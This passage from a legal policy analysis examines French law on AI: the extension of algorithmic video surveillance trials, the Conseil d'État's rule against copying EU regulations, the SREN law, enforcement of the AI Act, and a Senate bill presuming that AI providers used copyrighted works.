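The Senate debated the extension as Article 19 of the bill on 20 May 2026, according to the Sénat's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (2026). An amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale would have banned the software at political, trade union and protest gatherings. The reason given in its explanatory note was that a tool presented as exceptional for the Games was becoming lasting. Another amendment, by the deputy Paul Midy, would have legalised software that analyses customers' movements in supermarkets. The joint committee of deputies and senators dropped it, according to La Quadrature du Net.

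Parliament adopted the law in July, and Article 50 contains the extension. According to La Quadrature du Net, the article also allows authorisations of up to three months, which officials can renew for as long as the threat persists. The previous maximum was one month, also renewable. The Conseil d'État's opinion did not mention three-month authorisations and assumed that the existing safeguards would otherwise stay the same. Parliament therefore seems to have added the longer period afterwards, in which case the Conseil never reviewed it.

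On 14 August 2026, the Conseil constitutionnel upheld most of the law in decision 2026-915 DC but struck down several provisions, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). One of them would have let police officers and gendarmes in general use pseudonyms, and the court found its scope too imprecise, according to Boursorama's *Tous les policiers et gendarmes sous pseudonyme?* (2026). The Conseil d'État had warned in March that the bill set no limits on officers' use of pseudonyms. Article 50 remained in the law. In September, La Quadrature du Net noted that the minister's list of sites was still unknown and asked whether the evaluation committee would continue.

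### More testing, or a permanent measure in stages?

The best argument for continuing is that the first trial was too short to show whether the software detects weapons and crowd crushes reliably. Both are rare, so a limited number of concerts and matches may include too few of them to test it. Continuous use at exposed sites would provide far more data. If the Government gave up after mixed early results, it might lose a tool that could one day warn of a crush. The Government can also point out that the committee found no harm to freedoms and that the reports from both chambers favoured an extension.

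La Quadrature du Net calls the successive laws a "strategy of small steps" that brings the technology into daily life while avoiding a real debate on whether to accept it. The 2017 counter-terrorism law is a precedent for this concern. The CNCDH recalls that the Government presented it as a trial and that Parliament made its provisions permanent in 2021. One provision lets the interior minister restrict the movements of people considered a terrorist threat. The authorities issued 71 such orders in the first year and 547 during the Paris Games.

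Parliament can still let the trial end in 2030, and repeated extension does not prove that the Government has already decided to keep the software. But there is no agreed standard for ending the trial. Good results would support a permanent law, and mixed results have so far led to an extension. The indicators that the Conseil requested in 2022 could have provided such a standard. For example, Parliament could have decided to stop using the software to detect abandoned objects if operators confirmed fewer than half of those alerts.

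The wider scope also makes the next evaluation harder to interpret. If alerts are more accurate in 2029, the software may have improved, or a station concourse may be easier to analyse than a stadium crowd. Evaluators would have to report results for events and permanent sites separately to distinguish these explanations.

The 2025 extension is defensible because it let an inconclusive trial run again under the same rules, with a fixed reporting date. The 2026 extension is much harder to justify as an experiment. The Government requested it before the reopened trial could produce any results, and more than a year before the report due in September 2027. In 2022 the Conseil had accepted a trial "limited in time and space". The first law allowed 22 months and covered only events. The trial is now due to end more than seven years after it began, and it covers sites where officials can keep renewing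 the authorisation. The Conseil did not explain why such a long and broad trial still met its original description.

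## What French law may add to European rules on AI

In December 2022 the Conseil d'État could propose French safeguards for camera software because the European Union had not yet legislated on AI. The EU has since adopted the AI Act. Because the Act is a regulation, it applies directly in every member state, whereas a directive would have set a result and left each state to write its own law to achieve it. The French Parliament therefore has much less to decide about AI than it had in 2022, and the Conseil's advice is largely about the decisions that remain.

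### The rule against copying

The Conseil d'État's *Avis sur un projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d'adaptation* (no. 408470, 24 October 2024) concerns an EU adaptation bill (DDADUE), a recurrent type of bill that brings French law into line with many European texts at once. Several of the bill's articles repeated EU regulations. The Conseil objected that national law may contain only what is strictly necessary to carry out a regulation. It proposed removing the repeated provisions, and the Government agreed.

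The EU's Court of Justice has applied this rule since the *Variola* judgment of 1973, because a company that reads a European rule in a French code may take it for a French rule, and French judges may start to interpret it in their own way. The Conseil allows an exception where repetition makes the law clearer, but the exception must be limited and the Government must justify it.

The Conseil d'État restated the rule against copying in November 2022 and again, in nearly the same words, in opinion no. 410000 of 23 October 2025, *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d'adaptation au droit de l'Union européenne* (2025). Ministries evidently still copy, perhaps because a law full of cross-references is almost unreadable on its own.

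The part of the 2025 bill on geographical indications for craft products illustrates how little a national law needs to add to European rules. After the Conseil removed the provisions that duplicated those rules, the main ones left named the French patent office as the competent authority, gave its director the power to take decisions, and set out how those decisions would be published and who could carry out checks.

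France's freedom to set penalties can depend on a regulation's exact wording. In 2024 the Conseil d'État examined a regulation on pension products under which fines could reach "up to" 10% of a company's turnover. It read this as a ceiling that France could not exceed, although other clauses of the same article set only a minimum level for the maximum fine, which a state may exceed. A regulation on energy markets set companies' maximum fines as a share of turnover but gave no figure for cases where the turnover was impossible to establish. The Conseil held that Parliament should fill this gap, and accepted a maximum in euros.

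A French law that implements an EU regulation must still respect fundamental rights. The 2025 bill would have let Arcom, the broadcasting and online content regulator, inspect journalists' homes when enforcing EU rules on political advertising. The Conseil d'État rejected this power because it threatened the secrecy of journalists' sources.

### Platforms and data in the SREN bill

The bill that became the SREN law of May 2024 adapted French law to three EU regulations on digital markets, online services and data sharing. According to opinion no. 406991, the Conseil d'État's *Avis sur un projet de loi visant à sécuriser et réguler l'espace* (2023), the Government referred the bill on 4 April 2023, supplied the impact study on 20 April and sent its last correction on 27 April, the day the general assembly met. The Conseil saw no urgency that justified so short a timetable, and warned that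 such conditions could not fully guarantee the legal soundness of its review.

The Conseil d'État still applied the rule against copying European rules into French law. The bill made Arcom France's coordinator for the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU regulation on online platforms, and the Conseil proposed dropping whatever went beyond what the DSA strictly required. The bill also put Arcep, the telecoms regulator, in charge of companies that act as data-sharing intermediaries. The Conseil removed from the bill the powers that Arcep already held directly under the European text.

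The Government chose the DGCCRF, the economy ministry's directorate for competition and consumer protection, to supervise online marketplaces. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires supervisors to be independent, which is a hard condition for part of a ministry to meet. The bill therefore let only a judge order a marketplace to comply, as the DSA allows, and the Conseil did not object.

The bill also anticipated a fourth regulation, the Data Act, which the EU was still negotiating. To stop cloud companies from locking in their business customers, the bill required cloud services to work with competitors' and banned charges for moving data out. The ban applied immediately, while the draft Data Act gave companies three years. The Government argued that French companies would gain an advantage by preparing early. The Conseil found the measures lawful but doubted this argument, since early compliance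 also costs money. It asked the Government to at least support its claim in the impact study.

The early rules were useful only briefly, because the Data Act began to apply on 12 September 2025, less than sixteen months after the SREN law. Arcep's *Avis n° 2025-1765* (2025) describes a draft adaptation bill that would repeal the French technical rules for cloud services, and most of the pricing rules, from that date. Arcep also found a new point on which the draft went beyond the Data Act. The draft would have had Arcep issue guidelines on all data transfer charges, but the Data Act covers only those for changing provider or using several providers at once.

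The SREN law's most direct provisions on AI concern deepfakes, realistic images or recordings of a person that software has generated. The law extended an existing offence to people who publish such content without the person's consent, unless it is obvious or expressly stated that an algorithm produced it. It also created a separate offence for sexual deepfakes. The Conseil's comments on the bill's title about protecting citizens cover foreign propaganda outlets, the suspension of convicted users' accounts and a filter against fraudulent websites, but do not mention deepfakes. Parliament therefore seems to have added the deepfake offences later, without the Conseil's review. This is a loss, because the Conseil's role includes examining whether such limits on what people may publish are proportionate.

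### Who enforces the AI Act in France

The AI Act restricts member states more than the rule against copying does. The Conseil d'État's *Avis sur une proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'exploitation* (2026) explains that the Act exhaustively harmonises the rules on developing, selling and using AI systems. France may not add its own requirements on those subjects unless the Act expressly allows it. The Act does leave most of the enforcement to member states.

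Each state must designate at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the bodies that certify high-risk systems, and at least one market surveillance authority, which checks systems already on sale and can have them withdrawn. One market surveillance authority acts as the single point of contact. The states also set the penalties, within the limits in Article 99 of the Act. Fines for banned practices may be up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the Conseil read "up to" as it did in the pensions case, France could not exceed those figures.

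In September 2025 the Government published a plan under which existing regulators would each supervise AI in their own field. The DGCCRF and the ministry's directorate for enterprise would coordinate them. The AI Act also requires supervisors to act independently, so choosing a ministerial directorate may raise the same difficulty as it did under the DSA.

The draft that the Government sent to Arcep in the summer of 2025 shows how the plan would work for radio equipment, such as a wireless device that uses AI as a safety component. The Act treats this AI as high-risk if EU product law requires an outside body to assess the device before sale. Article 23-4 of the draft named the ANFR, the national frequencies agency, as a market surveillance authority for such systems. It also let the competition, customs and tax officials who already enforce the radio equipment rules look for breaches of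 the AI Act. Arcep found this coherent, because the ANFR and these officials already inspect the same devices. However, a company selling AI in several sectors may have to deal with several authorities, which makes the DGCCRF's coordination important.

Arcep gave its opinion on 4 September 2025, and the Government referred the adaptation bill to the Conseil d'État the next day. By the time the Conseil adopted opinion no. 410000 in October, the bill had almost 200 pages and 69 articles on unrelated subjects. The Conseil made no substantive comment on the choice of Arcep to enforce the Data Act, and the powers and penalties stayed as they were under the SREN law. It warned the Government that Arcom would need enough staff and money for its new role in political advertising.

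Meanwhile, on 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act that would delay the duties on high-risk systems and have its AI Office supervise some systems. Renaissance Numérique (2026), a French think tank, dates the political agreement to early May 2026, and that agreement led to Regulation 2026/1744. French provisions drafted in the summer of 2025 predate these changes and, unless revised, might give a French authority work that now belongs to the Commission.

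The economy minister presented a new bill to adapt French law to EU law on 25 November 2026, according to the Élysée's *Compte rendu du Conseil des ministres du 25 novembre 2026*. Its 52 articles range from the screening of foreign investment to environmental crime and the AI Act, according to *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l'avenir incertain*, published on 3 December by actuEL DJ, a news service for company lawyers. The Government released the Conseil's opinion and the impact study with the bill. Vie publique's official file, *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d'adaptation au droit de l'Union européenne*, links to both.

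By the standard of the earlier opinions, the AI articles should name the authorities, give them powers of investigation and set penalties within the European limits. They do not need to define a high-risk system, for example, because the Act already does.

The bill is late, since the AI Act gave member states until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities, almost sixteen months before the Council of Ministers discussed the text. Parliament may also be slow to act. actuEL DJ notes that it has still not adopted the previous adaptation bill. A French company can therefore have duties under the Act while the French law on enforcement is still a draft.

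### The presumption that an AI provider used a work

In December 2025 Laure Darcos and five other senators filed a bill to help authors, musicians and other rights holders sue AI companies. The bill changes what a claimant has to prove in court rather than regulating AI. The president of the Senate sent it to the Conseil on 19 February 2026.

Developers train models on huge quantities of material, some of it copyrighted, that bots copy from the internet. They rely on a 2019 EU directive's copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of content. The exception covers content that the developer accessed lawfully, unless the rights holder has opted out, for example through a machine-readable notice on a website. A rights holder who suspects a breach must first prove that the developer used the work, but only the developer knows what it used.

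Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content. The senators thought these requirements would not give copyright holders enough evidence to win a lawsuit. Under their bill, a court would presume that an AI system had exploited a protected work if one indication made this plausible, unless the defendant proved otherwise.

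The general assembly adopted opinion no. 410652 on 19 March 2026. It found no obstacle in constitutional or European law but proposed several changes, and the senators agreed to the main ones.

| Bill as filed | The Conseil's wording | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The work was "exploited" | The work was "used" | "Exploited" evokes the right of reproduction, which only EU law may define |
| No limit on the type of case | Civil cases only | The senators did not intend it for criminal trials |
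| Exploited "by the artificial intelligence system" | Used by the provider of the model or of the system | The company selling an application may not have trained the model inside it |
| Nothing on pending cases | Applies to pending cases, except final judgments | The senators wanted this, and the law must say so expressly |

#### Why France may legislate

The Conseil first had to explain why France may adopt this rule even though it may not add to the AI Act. It relied on procedural autonomy, the principle that each member state organises its own court procedure, including the rules of proof, within limits set by EU law. The bill leaves the definition of copyright infringement unchanged and affects only how a claimant proves a fact. The AI Act also leaves EU copyright law unchanged.

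Procedural autonomy is subject to two conditions. A state may not treat claims based on EU law less favourably than similar domestic claims, and it may not make EU rights impossible in practice or excessively difficult to enforce. The presumption easily meets both conditions, because it applies to both kinds of claim and makes suing easier.

The Conseil took the point about rules of proof from *Sanofi Pasteur*, a 2017 judgment of the Court of Justice on a vaccine that a patient blamed for his multiple sclerosis. The Court also held in that judgment that national law cannot treat causation as automatically proven whenever certain predetermined facts are present, because the EU directive on defective products puts the burden of proof on the victim. The Conseil did not discuss this limit. The French bill probably respects it, because the bill does not fix in advance which facts count and the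 judge must still find the use plausible.

#### Why the trial remains fair

The presumption concerns whether a work was used, not whether that use was an infringement. A company may have used a novel lawfully, so the judge must still decide whether the use amounted to reproduction, whether the company had lawful access, whether the author had validly opted out, and whether the use harmed the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably harmed the author's legitimate interests.

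The defendant can also rebut the presumption by producing its records or asking for a court-appointed expert, who would work under rules that protect trade secrets. The judge weighs everything both sides submit. The Conseil concluded that the bill respects the rights of the defence and does not put the defendant at a clear disadvantage, which is the European Court of Human Rights' test for equality between the parties. In its view, the bill reduces an existing inequality, since only the provider has the information.

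A single indication is enough to start the process, and the Conseil interprets "indication" broadly. It could be an answer from the system, a technical report, a scientific article, a public admission by the company, or a document that came out in foreign litigation.

#### How a lawsuit would work

Suppose a French novelist discovers that a writing assistant can reproduce two pages of her book almost word for word. A small Paris company sells the assistant, which runs on an American developer's model. Without the presumption, she would have to convince the court that the developer had copied her novel, even though she has no access to the model's training data.

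Under the Conseil's wording, she sues both companies and files the two pages as an indication that they used the novel. If the judge finds that use plausible, the companies must answer. The Paris company may show that it added no texts of its own, and ask the court to make the developer bear any damages. The developer may show that its training data did not contain the novel and that the assistant found the pages through a live web search. That would help the developer, but the Paris company could then have to explain its own use of the novel.

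If neither can rebut the presumption, the court considers the exception for data mining. The novelist has a strong claim if the developer took the book from a pirate site, because that access was unlawful. She may well lose if the developer copied a lawful online edition that carried no opt-out. If she wins, the French court can compensate only the damage she suffered in France, wherever the developer trained the model.

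#### Objections to the presumption

The bill leaves intact the data-mining exception, which is developers' main legal defence. A harder objection is that a company may struggle to prove that it did not use a work. A large developer can search its training data if it kept adequate records, but a small company that builds on someone else's model cannot search that model's data, and may settle a weak claim rather than pay for experts. Suing the model provider as well reduces this problem but does not spare the small company a lawsuit.

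Providers could also argue that the bill adds to the AI Act indirectly. The Act requires a public summary of training content, whereas a provider who wants to rebut the presumption may have to open its full records. The Conseil d'État distinguishes a duty to the public from evidence in a lawsuit, which seems sound, especially if only an expert bound to secrecy sees the records. But the Conseil goes too far in saying that the rule does not hinder the development of AI. Some developers will keep more records or avoid doubtful sources because of it, which is presumably part of what the senators want.

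The Conseil's own draft has a small flaw, because it extends the presumption to model providers but still requires the indication to relate to the development, deployment or output of "this system". The Conseil takes "development" to include training the model, so a court would probably accept evidence about the model alone. Adding "model" to that phrase would remove the doubt.

The classification as a rule of proof also affects whether France must notify the Commission of the bill. France must notify new technical rules for online services before adopting them, and courts cannot enforce a rule that France failed to notify. The Government had promised to notify the SREN bill's cloud measures. The Conseil considered notification unnecessary for the present bill because it does not restrict the sale or use of AI. If a court disagreed, claimants could lose the presumption in the middle of a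 case.

The Senate passed the bill in April 2026 and sent it to the Assemblée nationale. If the final law keeps the clause on pending cases, authors who have already sued can also rely on the presumption.
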